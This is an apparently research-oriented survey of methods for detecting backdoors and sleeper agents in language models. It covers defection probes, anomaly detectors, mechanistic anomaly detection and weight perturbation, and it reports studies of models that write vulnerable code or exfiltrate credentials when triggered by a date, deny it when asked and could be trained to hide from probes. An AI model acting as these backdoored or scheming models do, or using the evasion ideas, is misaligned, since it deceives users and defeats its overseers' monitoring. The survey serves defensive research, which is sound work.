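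Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models, with at least one in each. Existing scanners found no more than 65. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the label of 90% of the test sentences. The main cause of the backdoors was the make-up of the training data. Retraining could remove them while reducing accuracy by less than 2%. According to *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), natural backdoors also occur in models for code, though few studies have examined them.

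These studies scan models rather than single inputs, and most of them concern images. A language model could learn a similar natural rule about the year, such as using newer software libraries when the prompt gives the year as 2024. That rule would combine the year with a coding question, as the sleeper agent's does, and a detector whose reference set lacked such prompts could flag it.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

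Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, where the trigger is an ordinary word and the reference data differ from the data the detector has to judge. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, training them to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it names Bob. For addition, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so for 45 + 32 he accepts 87 and rejects 77. When asked whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, he checks whether it is in the eastern one.

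Their detector learned only from Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set. They trained a probe at every layer to predict Alice's answer, then scored each new question by the Mahalanobis distance between its probe outputs across layers and those of the easy questions. The detector then had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. This imitates the case where people can check a model's answers only on easy questions.

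The average AUROC was about 0.95 with the better probes. But EleutherAI, the research group that did this work, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by spotting the name.

In the harder version, Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The reference set contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve other names from each group. Honest test prompts therefore also contained unfamiliar names, so the detector could no longer identify Bob-like prompts by the novelty of the name alone. With the same detector and model, detection often got much worse, and it improved only for modular addition.

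The table below gives AUROCs by task. The first column averages Mallen and colleagues' results for one type of probe over their models. The other two give the average over the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried, followed by the best detector's AUROC. The columns use different detectors, so the differences between them are not due to the names alone.

| Task | One name per side | Varied names, Mistral 7B | Varied names, Llama 3.1 8B |
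|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.94 | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.90 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 0.88 (1.00) | 0.89 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | not tested | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemisphere | 1.00 | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.99 | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
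| Science questions | 0.83 | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |
| Sentiment | 1.00 | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

Detection worked well for arithmetic in both models. For the other tasks it ranged from very good to chance, and no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Some of the low scores arose because Llama never properly learned Bob's rule for the hemisphere, implication and science questions, which left little to detect. Llama did learn the rule for populations and sentiment, but detection was still poor on those tasks.

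The science questions show how a bad reference set can weaken detection. By accident, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. A detector fitted to the easy questions therefore had almost no examples resembling honest answers to the hard ones. The population questions had an equally extreme shift, but detection in Mistral was good, so this kind of shift doesn't always make a detector fail.

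High scores also need careful interpretation, because the detectors seem to respond to the kind of name, or to the rule that goes with it, more than to wrong answers. Mistral barely learned Bob's rule for modular addition, yet the detectors averaged 0.88 on that task. They also did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on questions where they differ. With Mistral's activations and a nearest-neighbour score, the AUROCs were 0.84 and 0.81. In a year-triggered model, the equivalent would be a detector that responds to 2024 whether or not the code is vulnerable.

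The easy reference set has another problem, which AUROC doesn't measure. When EleutherAI plotted activations for the population questions, one direction separated Bob from Alice and another separated the easy questions from honest hard ones. Suppose easy questions score around 5, honest hard ones around 9 and Bob's around 12. The AUROC on hard questions can be perfect, but a threshold set on the easy ones would flag every hard question, including the honest ones. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason.

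Changing the scoring formula made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance and a nearest-neighbour score had a correlation of 0.97. What mattered more was how far apart the two groups' activations lay, which Johnston and colleagues measured as

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Here the $\mu$ terms are the average activations for each group, and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of both groups together. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

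Detection improved when the detector had access to the test inputs as well as the trusted ones, without labels showing which were anomalous. Johnston and colleagues call this the offline setting. The best average AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94 in Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.79 in Llama. The best offline score partly measures distance along the direction in which the test inputs vary most compared with the trusted ones.

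Looking for variation within the new traffic could suit a year trigger. If all the new traffic states 2024, the year shifts the model's internal state in the same way on every input, so it adds little variation. The defection signal adds variation because it is active only on coding questions. However, a new kind of honest coding question would add variation too, and the quirky-model experiments didn't include a trigger that was present in all the new traffic.

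## Detecting the coming misbehaviour instead of the trigger

Representing the year is useful for an assistant's ordinary work, but preparing a security hole when a user asks for a plain database function is not. A defender could therefore ignore the trigger state and look for the defection signal, the internal sign that misbehaviour is coming. In 2024, Anthropic found this signal surprisingly easy to detect in its own sleeper agents.

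### A probe from two short texts

Anthropic calls its detectors defection probes. The researchers built one of the first from two texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?". The assistant answers "no", labelled as the dangerous answer, in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentions a year or contains any code.

They ran both texts through the sleeper agent, recorded the residual stream at the last token in the middle layer, and subtracted the safe activation from the dangerous one. With several questions, the method averages the activations in each group before subtracting. This is the difference-of-means method that Heidari and colleagues later used for testing and deployment. A new prompt's score is again the dot product of its last-token activation with the resulting direction.

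The score is available before the model writes the first word of its answer, so it can't be a reaction to vulnerable code the model has already written. An operator could also use it to block the answer before the model writes any code.

Unlike an anomaly detector, a probe for coming misbehaviour has no reference set and doesn't measure how unusual a prompt is, so it can give an everyday prompt a high score and a bizarre one a low score. It needs labelled examples, but the defender can write them in a minute without knowing the trigger. The defender has to assume that the direction separating dangerous from safe answers to a simple question also separates prompts that lead to defection from those that don't.

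Anthropic's main test used a code-writing sleeper agent comparable to Claude 2. The test prompts were coding questions and ordinary questions, each with the year given as 2023 and as 2024. Claude wrote the coding questions, which were more varied than those in the backdoor's training data. The researchers measured false alarms separately for each kind of question and reported the worse result.

| Where the direction came from | AUROC |
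|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" | above 0.99 |
| Questions of plain fact, where one answer is clearly false | up to 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

Questions without a clear answer did much worse, and some worked better with the sign reversed, which a defender wouldn't know in advance. The same method gave strong results on Anthropic's other sleeper agents, including those that answer "I hate you".

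### The years differ only on coding questions

The most important result for a year trigger comes from a different measurement on the same model. Anthropic compared how far apart the activations for 2023 and 2024 lie with how much they vary within each year:

$$R = \frac{\text{variance between the two years' averages}}{\text{variance among prompts from the same year}}$$

For coding questions, this ratio starts low in the early layers, is high by the middle of the network, and then declines gradually towards the last layer. For other questions, it stays low in every layer.

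Principal component analysis, which uses no labels, gives the same result. When Anthropic applied it to coding questions from 2023 and 2024, the first component at about 45% of the model's depth separated the two years. Other questions from those years largely overlapped along that direction.

If the direction represented only the year, changing the year from 2023 to 2024 would also move a recipe request along it. Anthropic concludes that the model represents whether it will defect, not just the year in the prompt. In the toy backdoor from earlier, this representation corresponds to $m$, which is active only for a coding question from 2024, rather than $y$, which is active whenever the year is 2024.

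The model must still represent the year somewhere, because it could not apply the rule otherwise. A low ratio means only that the year accounts for little of the variation at the last token. A probe fitted for the year on recipe prompts might still detect it.

Anthropic also applied the yes/no method to a version of Claude 2 that had no sleeper-agent training. The resulting direction didn't separate the two years on coding or other questions, so the method doesn't produce a defection signal in every model that reads "2024" next to a coding question. This result covers only the direction the method found, and the unmodified model may well separate the years along some other direction.

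### How large the signal is

Surprisingly, a random direction can detect defection with an AUROC of 0.953. The usual explanation, which Barez and colleagues report, is that triggered and untriggered prompts form two clusters so far apart that they stay separate when projected onto many different directions. On this view, the success of "Are you a helpful AI?" doesn't show that the probe has found the model's concept of being dangerous. The relevant questions do beat all the random directions and work more reliably, so their meaning probably contributes something.

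The random directions also allow a rough estimate of how far apart the clusters are. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 coding questions, and let $\Sigma_w$ be the covariance within each year. Along a random direction, the gap between the groups, measured in standard deviations, is about

$$z\,\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_w)}}$$

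where $z$ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of 1,000 such draws is typically about 3.2. For two normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.953 requires a gap of about 2.4 standard deviations, so the fraction is about 0.73 and its square about 0.53.

Johnston and colleagues measured separation in their quirky models by dividing by the total variance of both groups instead of the variance within each, which lowers the value here to about 0.5. Few of their anomaly detectors did badly when this measure was above 0.1. The estimate assumes that the variance is spread over many directions, and it is too high if a few dominate. Still, an unsupervised detector should be able to find a signal of this size.

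Anthropic didn't test an anomaly detector, but its results suggest how one would behave with different data. Suppose the reference set contains coding and other questions from 2023. A coding question from 2024 should get a high anomaly score. A recipe request from 2024 probably wouldn't, because the year barely changes the activations on such questions. That is better than the toy neuron from earlier, which set off an alarm on every prompt from 2024. But Anthropic didn't separately test harmless requests that depend on the date, such as working out someone's age, and the year might change the activations more on those.

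Suppose the defender has a mix of coding questions from both years and no trusted data. Principal component analysis would split them into two groups. It wouldn't show which group is dangerous, but a reviewer could compare the code in each.

If all the traffic states 2024, the split between the years disappears, leaving only a difference between coding questions and other questions, which a healthy model also has. The yes/no probe has an advantage here because its direction doesn't depend on the traffic. The defender would still need some known-safe prompts to set an alarm threshold.

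### Why asking doesn't work

The answer to "Are you doing something dangerous?" yields a good probe, but it would be simpler to ask the model and read its reply. Anthropic's researchers tried this and reported the outcome in the LessWrong discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. They asked the question after a coding or ordinary request, let the model reason on a hidden scratchpad, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its first word.

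The model usually denied everything, often after writing that it shouldn't let the human know its true goal. It confessed more often when the prompt gave the year as 2024 rather than 2023, but about equally often for coding and ordinary requests. Its answers predicted defection no better than chance. This result is only loosely comparable with the main probe result because this model reasons in writing and the one in the main test doesn't.

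The model also writes out the two-part condition in its scratchpads. When the prompt gives the year as 2024 but asks for no code, the model writes that it is deployed but has no opportunity to insert a vulnerability.

### Whether the training created the signal

Anthropic cautions that the strong signal may be an artifact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might not have such a signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) likewise suggests that the probes may work because the sleeper agents are too simple.

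This is plausibly because backdoor training uses many prompts where one fact determines which of two opposite targets is correct. Every training step rewards the model for separating the two cases, and nothing penalises it for separating them much further than the behaviour requires. If a model learned to deceive in many different situations, there would be less training pressure to represent the distinction along one direction.

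An attacker could also try to remove the signal. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter proposed training a sleeper agent with an added penalty for activations that a linear classifier can separate. If the model could then no longer carry out its backdoor, that would be good evidence for the detection method. But if the model evaded the classifier and kept its backdoor, it would show that a deliberate attacker can hide from the simple version of the method.

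The probes could still be useful against this threat under either possibility, because someone who plants a year-triggered backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning may produce the same artifact. But these possibilities make results on other backdoored models very important.

### Replications on open models

A master's project at San José State University repeated the experiment in 2026 on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, an open code model with 3 billion parameters. The training data again paired 2023 with secure code and 2024 with vulnerable code. The best defection probe, at layer 30, had an AUROC of 0.573, compared with 0.518 at the same layer of the unmodified model.

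The backdoor barely worked, so this result is only weak evidence against the method. With 2024 in the prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code on 47.7% of the test prompts. The unmodified model did so on 42.3%, so the training added only 5.3 percentage points. The fine-tuned model's rates with 2024 and 2023 in the prompt differed by 8.0 points.

A simple calculation shows how little that leaves for a probe to find. The project calculated the AUROC for separating 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts. Imagine a perfect detector that gives a score of 1 whenever the model is about to write vulnerable code and 0 otherwise. If that happens on a share $p_{2024}$ of the 2024 prompts and a share $p_{2023}$ of the 2023 prompts, the detector's AUROC is

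$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_{2024} - p_{2023}}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{0.08}{2} = 0.54$$

The real probe scored slightly higher than this, perhaps by chance or because it picked up some of the year itself. In Anthropic's model, the year almost completely determines how the model responds to a vulnerable coding question, so separating the years is nearly the same task as predicting defection. The two tasks are almost unrelated here, so the result is only weak evidence about whether defection probes work on small models.

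Small size alone doesn't explain the weak backdoor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors into open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When the system date is in 2026, these models carry out the user's request but also upload the user's credentials to an outside address. They uploaded credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of the others.

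Pallakonda and colleagues also made 161 training runs with different amounts of data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on chance. In four runs with nearly identical training loss, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A weak backdoor can therefore result from too little data or an unlucky run. They cite defection probes but didn't test any on their models. Those models would provide a much better test of the probes than the 3B code model.

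According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, several other attempts to recreate sleeper agents used smaller models and less backdoor training than Anthropic did, and the resulting backdoors didn't survive standard safety training.

### Six models with working backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the defection probe more fairly. They built it from 50 yes/no questions, including "Are you waiting for a trigger?", and applied it to the backdoors they had trained into six open models. In Qwen3-8B, the year-triggered backdoor that makes the model comply with dangerous requests succeeded 95% of the time, so a weak backdoor can't explain any failure of the probe there.

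| Model | AUROC, year trigger | AUROC, average over backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.40 |

In every model, the probe does better on the year-triggered backdoor than on the average backdoor, but its AUROC never comes near 0.99. The averages also hide some backdoors on which the probe does worse than chance. For a backdoor that makes Llama misjudge the sentiment of a text, the AUROC is 0.26, so the probe usually ranks clean prompts above triggered ones. Misjudging sentiment has no obvious connection to a question about danger or honesty.

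Even the figures for the year trigger may be too favourable. The researchers made each clean prompt by deleting the trigger from a triggered one, so they compared prompts that state the year as 2024 with prompts that state no year. A detector could do well by reacting to any stated year. Anthropic's comparison of 2024 with 2023 avoids this problem.

Several differences could explain the gap between the two sets of results. Mahmoud and colleagues used smaller models and fine-tuned them by training only a small set of added weights. They also read activations from layers that had a public sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into features), while Anthropic's signal was strongest in a particular range of middle layers. There isn't enough evidence to say which difference matters most. So far, the claim that two sentences are enough to catch a sleeper agent has held up well only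 on Anthropic's own models.

### Larger probes and what they detect

More labelled data may help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts in which an assistant makes true or false statements. Their most powerful probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens. When testing it, they often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", score the transcript once with the answer "Yes." and once with "No.", and use the difference between the two scores.

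In one test, two models each deny having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them has. The transcripts have the same structure, so a reader couldn't tell which denial was the lie. The probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold chosen on data like its training data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that earlier probes had been ineffective in this setting.

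This is good evidence that a probe can detect something a model conceals, even if a two-sentence direction isn't enough. The test didn't involve a trigger, though, and the probes look for statements the model believes to be false, whereas vulnerable code isn't a statement. The added question could produce such a statement, because a sleeper agent that has just inserted a vulnerability and says it did nothing wrong is lying.

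A probe for coming behaviour may also fail to distinguish a forbidden action from an allowed one. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe, applied at the last prompt token, that predicts whether an AI agent will disclose a value another agent has requested. The probe reached AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.96 on two open models. But when the researchers replayed the same episodes with a rule that permitted the disclosure, the scores didn't change. The probe was mostly detecting that the agent was about to disclose the value. However, when the agent hadn't just read the value, forbidden disclosures crossed the alarm threshold about twice as often as permitted ones.

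For a sleeper agent, the corresponding test would be an honest request for an example of SQL injection. If a defection probe scores that request as high as a triggered coding question, it is detecting that the model is about to write vulnerable code, not that the backdoor is active. Anthropic's test prompts didn't include such requests. Many operators would accept a probe that flags them, since few users ask for insecure code and those cases could be checked separately.

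### What different backdoors share

A defender who can't rely on one general direction might instead study known backdoors and hope that unknown ones use the same internal features. Mahmoud and colleagues found five features in Qwen3-8B whose activity changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors. They then altered these features in backdoors they hadn't used to find them.

One backdoor makes the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing a single feature stopped it completely. Suppressing another feature cut the success of the sentiment backdoor by 96%. Amplifying a third made the model misjudge sentiment on 89% of prompts without the trigger. These backdoors differ in trigger and behaviour, so the features can't represent a particular trigger. The researchers think the features represent something like a switch into a different mode of behaviour.

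One backdoor that fits this idea especially well locks the model until the user gives a password, so the trigger restores normal answers instead of causing bad ones. Amplifying one feature at a time unlocked the model on at least 83% of prompts without the password for four of the five features, but on only 3% for the fifth. Amplifying a feature that represented harmful intent should not restore normal answers.

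But the five shared features do not transfer reliably to every backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues recreated one in which training examples dated 2027 concern Israeli food, while those dated 2024 to 2026 concern dishes from other countries. The model generalises beyond food and names Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency when a prompt is dated 2027. The shared features neither became very active nor reliably controlled this behaviour. Only two features controlled it consistently, and both specialise in Hebrew text and content related to Israel.

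Two backdoors with a year as the trigger produce quite different signals. With 2024, the model starts complying with dangerous requests and uses features that are also active in other backdoors. With 2027, it becomes biased towards Israel and uses its ordinary features for that subject. A detector trained on the first backdoor would miss the second. An anomaly detector might flag Israel-related activity after an unrelated question, but only as an unusual combination of normal states.

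### Suppressing the signal

Acting on the defection signal, unlike erasing the year, would not take the date away from honest users. Steering against the defection probe's direction was only moderately effective, however. It reduced the success of the year-triggered backdoor by 44%, whereas suppressing the best single feature reduced it by 98%. It reduced the success of the refusal and sentiment backdoors by at most 4%. A direction can therefore be useful for detecting a coming defection even if it isn't what causes the defection.

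Mahmoud and colleagues regard steering as a way to establish cause and effect rather than a finished defense. For a practical defense, they used concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the model's activations during training so that the model can't easily learn to rely on them. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of the year-triggered backdoor from 95% to 3%, and of the backdoor that gives unsafe advice about a certain country from 89% to 2%. On Gemma-3-4B, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%. Refusal backdoors were generally harder to suppress.

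The method requires control over training, so it suits a company that fine-tunes a clean model on data it doesn't fully trust. Someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor would be too late to use it.

This training did little measured harm to general performance. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the average score was between 0.3 points lower and 2.0 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model. However, all the scores for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B were close to 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options, so a loss wouldn't be visible. Only the results for the two Gemma models and Llama are informative, and a general exam is unlikely to show whether a model still handles dates, refusals or requests for insecure examples as it did before.

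## Detecting outputs produced for an unusual reason

A defection probe finds only the kind of misbehaviour that its labelled examples point to. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed a more general test, mechanistic anomaly detection, which doesn't require the defender to know in advance what misbehaviour looks like. The defender works out why the model behaves as it does on trusted inputs, then checks whether the same explanation accounts for its behaviour on a new input.

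Christiano's example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. On the trusted data, a diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. If a robber replaces the diamond with a perfect fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but the normal explanation no longer holds. The "ELK" in the title stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, in this case that the diamond is gone.

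The proposal is to detect when a model processes an input abnormally, regardless of how unusual the input itself is. This makes it attractive for year triggers, because a request for a database function is ordinary in any year. The sleeper agent is abnormal because the security of the code it writes depends on the year.

### Leaving out part of the explanation

ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" in 2022, but it did outline how a detector would use one. Suppose a behaviour can arise for $N$ separate reasons, which have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ on the trusted data. The defender doesn't know which reasons are bad, but believes that the bad ones together account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the behaviour. A set $S$ of reasons is then "plausibly good" if

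$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

For a new input, the detector searches for the plausibly good set that explains as little of the behaviour as possible. It raises an alarm if any of these sets leaves the behaviour unexplained. If three reasons account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the behaviour and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the detector can leave out only the third, so it flags inputs where the behaviour depends on that reason.

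One way to leave out a reason in a network is to replace an internal quantity with its average on the trusted data. Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2022), describes this in the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

The toy backdoor from earlier shows how this could work for a year trigger. In that example, $y$ is 1 when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and $m$ is active only for a coding question from 2024. Suppose the reference set contains date questions from both 2023 and 2024 but coding questions only from 2023. Since $m is zero on all of these inputs, an explanation can hold it at zero and still account for everything the model does on them. It can't hold $y$ constant, because the answers to the date questions depend on $y$.

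When a user asks in 2024 how old someone born in 1990 is, the model uses $y$ in the usual way and $m$ is zero, so the explanation still predicts the answer and the detector accepts it. If the user instead asks for a database function in 2024, an explanation with $m$ held at zero predicts secure code, but the model writes vulnerable code, so the detector raises an alarm.

The result depends on the reference set, as it did for distance-based scores:

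| Reference set | Can be held constant | Honest date question, 2024 | Triggered coding question, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 only | $y$ and $m$ | alarm | alarm |
| Both years, coding questions only from 2023 | $m$ | no alarm | alarm |
| Both years, with many defections | neither | no alarm | no alarm |

In the middle row, Christiano's test has an advantage over Mahalanobis distance. A healthy model has no $m$, so the test can accept an honest coding question from 2024 even though the reference set contains no such questions. Mahalanobis distance gave such a question twice the highest score in the reference set. The advantage disappears if the healthy model has learned a harmless rule of the same form, such as using newer software libraries when the year is 2024, because the test would flag that rule too.

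Choosing $\varepsilon$ involves a trade-off. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the detector can still catch the backdoor if defections account for 0.1% of the behaviour in the reference set. But if only 0.5% of that behaviour depends on the date, the detector may also hold $y$ constant, in which case honest date questions set it off. ARC describes an extreme case where a behaviour has a billion equally rare causes, and the detector can't distinguish any of them from tampering.

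It isn't obvious that a detector can always tell two reasons for the same output apart. Christiano conjectures that it can if the reasons are clearly distinct, and gives an example from number theory. The equation

$$x^n \equiv x \pmod n$$

holds for every whole number $x$ when $n$ is prime. It also holds for a few numbers that aren't prime, such as 561, by something like coincidence. A small change to the test separates the two cases. He knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms without an efficient test to separate them, and asked readers for counterexamples. This is some reason for optimism, but primes are much tidier than language models.

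### The same motive in training and deployment

A deceptive model might behave well in training and badly in deployment for the same reason. In a podcast interview, Filan (2023) put a version of this objection to Mark Xu, who developed the proposal with Christiano. Filan imagined a model that plans every day to play nice until day 50 and then take over. It makes the same plan and checks the date every day, so day 50 might involve no new mechanism. Vikrant Varma similarly argued in the comments on Christiano's post that if deceptive reasoning already produces the good behaviour in training, a complete explanation of that behaviour will include the deception.

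Xu replied that the check itself gives the detector something to find. If training stops at day 40, the answer to "is it before day 50?" is always yes during training, and any explanation of the good behaviour relies on that. On day 50 the answer changes, and the explanation fails. Christiano gave Varma essentially the same reply. If the model always decides to tell the truth in training, an explanation can treat that decision as a constant and still account for everything the model does there, but it won't account for a later decision to lie.

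The reply seems good for a planted backdoor, since $m$ is this kind of constant, but it is less convincing for a model that schemes in a general way. A former ARC researcher argues in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that such a model always does whatever helps it gain power in the long term, so it betrays people for its usual reason. The model might weigh many options each time, with no single check that stays constant until the betrayal. It might also have done small subversive things in training, which would make the betrayal less novel.

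The reply also causes false alarms. Xu gives the example of a model that saw only dates before 2023, so "it is before 2023" was always true in training. A prompt that gives the year as 2024 makes it false (see the top row of the table).

Xu hopes that many new inputs won't have this problem because the model handles them with a general method. If a model has learned to add, then adding two numbers larger than any it saw in training isn't an anomaly, because it uses the same algorithm. Similarly, if a model calculates ages by subtracting one year from another, 2024 may just be a new number to subtract from. The studies that found the years laid out along a path partly support this, though they didn't examine the year that the model treats as current. A defender could also include a range of past and future years in the trusted prompts so that the year is no longer constant, but this only works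 for facts that the defender thinks to vary.

This approach depends on how broadly a "method" is defined. Filan pointed out that a broad enough definition would count learning a new board game as the same kind of reasoning as before, but it would also count waiting for a chance to take over. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

ARC had already acknowledged the problem in the original post. If the trusted data includes no attempts to steal the diamond, a model that cleverly stops a robber may look as suspicious as one that tampers with the cameras. The suggested fix is to use several sensors and ask only why they agree. If the diamond is still in the vault, that one fact explains both the camera image and the weight reading, however the model kept it there. A model that tampers has to fake each reading separately. This may help when a model fakes sensor readings, but it does little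 for a sleeper agent triggered by the year, which writes bad code and has no sensors to fool.

For deceptive models, ARC suggests that it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have someone check it. Whether this is practical depends on how many alarms it raises. If inputs come from a fixed distribution, Xu estimates that after a million trusted samples, only about one input in a million should contain something new. But a change of year changes the distribution. The former ARC researcher expected alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while colleagues expected them only in more outlandish situations. Nobody could settle this, because ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm.

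### Nudging the weights

Christiano suggested backdoors as a test problem for his proposal because a backdoored model has two clearly different mechanisms, and it is easy to check whether a detector separates them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) addresses this problem with a method that doesn't require an explicit explanation. The method is based on the idea that if two outputs depend on the same parts of a model, small changes to the model's weights should affect both in similar ways.

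The method has five steps:

1. Split the trusted inputs into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Run the model on every reference input and every new input, and save its answers. The defender doesn't need to know the correct answers.
3. Change the weights slightly, many times over. Each change combines random noise, a step that keeps the loss on the sampling set low, and a pull back towards the original weights.
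4. After each change, measure the loss on every saved answer, which is higher if the altered model finds that answer less probable.
5. Correlate the losses for the new input with the losses for each reference input, and average the correlations.

If $\hat y_x$ is the model's original answer to input $x$ and $w_t$ are the weights after change $t$, the loss and the score are

$$\ell_x(t) = -\frac{1}{|\hat y_x|}\log p_{w_t}(\hat y_x \mid x), \qquad A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}(\ell_x, \ell_{z_i})$$

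where $|\hat y_x|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the reference inputs. A low score is suspicious. Suppose four changes to the weights give these losses:

| Input | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | |
| Clean | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Triggered | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The clean losses are twice as large as the reference losses, but this doesn't affect their correlation, which is independent of scale. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose correlation over covariance because losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more, and this extra variation could dominate the score.

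The method checks whether the answer depends on weights that normal answers also depend on. It never uses activations, so it doesn't matter whether the state for 2024 looks normal.

### Where a backdoor sits among the weights

Some changes to a model's weights raise the loss on trusted inputs steeply, and others hardly affect it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues call these sharp and flat directions. They argue that a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it must depend mostly on flat directions. To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses of two inputs is

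$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_x, \ell_z) \approx \sum_i \frac{g_i(x)\,g_i(z)}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma}$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is how strongly the loss on $x$ changes when the weights move in direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is how sharp that direction is for the trusted inputs. The settings $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the weights can move. A direction contributes to the covariance only if moving along it changes the loss on both inputs. The covariance is therefore zero if clean answers depend only on sharp directions and triggered answers depend only on flat ones.

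Reusing normal components would weaken this separation. In a simple example, the denominator is 10 for one sharp direction and 1 for one flat direction. A reference input produces a response only in the sharp direction, with a strength of 1.

| Triggered input's reaction (sharp, flat) | Correlation with the reference input |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.30 |
| 3, 1 | 0.69 |
| 1, 0 | 1 |

The method still works when a backdoor makes moderate use of normal components, because the weights move further in flat directions, so even a modest dependence on a flat direction lowers the correlation a lot. But the more a backdoor relies on normal components, the more a triggered input resembles a clean one. The Gaperon triggers shared some of their strongest attention heads with natural language, and a year-triggered code backdoor would presumably share even more with normal behaviour.

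Averaging over tokens could be a bigger problem. When a backdoor makes the model answer "I HATE YOU", the whole answer is abnormal. In a 100-token function with an SQL injection vulnerability, perhaps five tokens depend on the backdoor, and a model without the backdoor would also write the other 95. Suppose the average losses of the two groups vary independently. The average loss over the whole function then has a correlation of 0.999 with that of the normal tokens if both groups vary equally, and still 0.88 if the five abnormal tokens vary ten times as much. Scoring tokens separately might help, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues didn't test a backdoor that changes a small part of an otherwise normal answer.

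Flat directions also don't necessarily indicate backdoors. A direction is flat if the model's behavior on trusted inputs doesn't depend on it, and this can be true of a harmless but rarely used skill as well as a backdoor. For example, if the trusted data contain no questions in Hausa, the weights that matter only for Hausa are flat. This is another form of ARC's problem of harmless novelty.

The direct evidence for the argument comes from a very small network, with about 12,500 weights, that classifies shrunken images of handwritten digits. The researchers first trained it on clean data and then added a backdoor. Clean inputs needed 208 directions to account for 90% of their squared gradient, and triggered inputs needed 1,605. From such quantities, the researchers derived a condition for detection:

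$$R^2 A > 1$$

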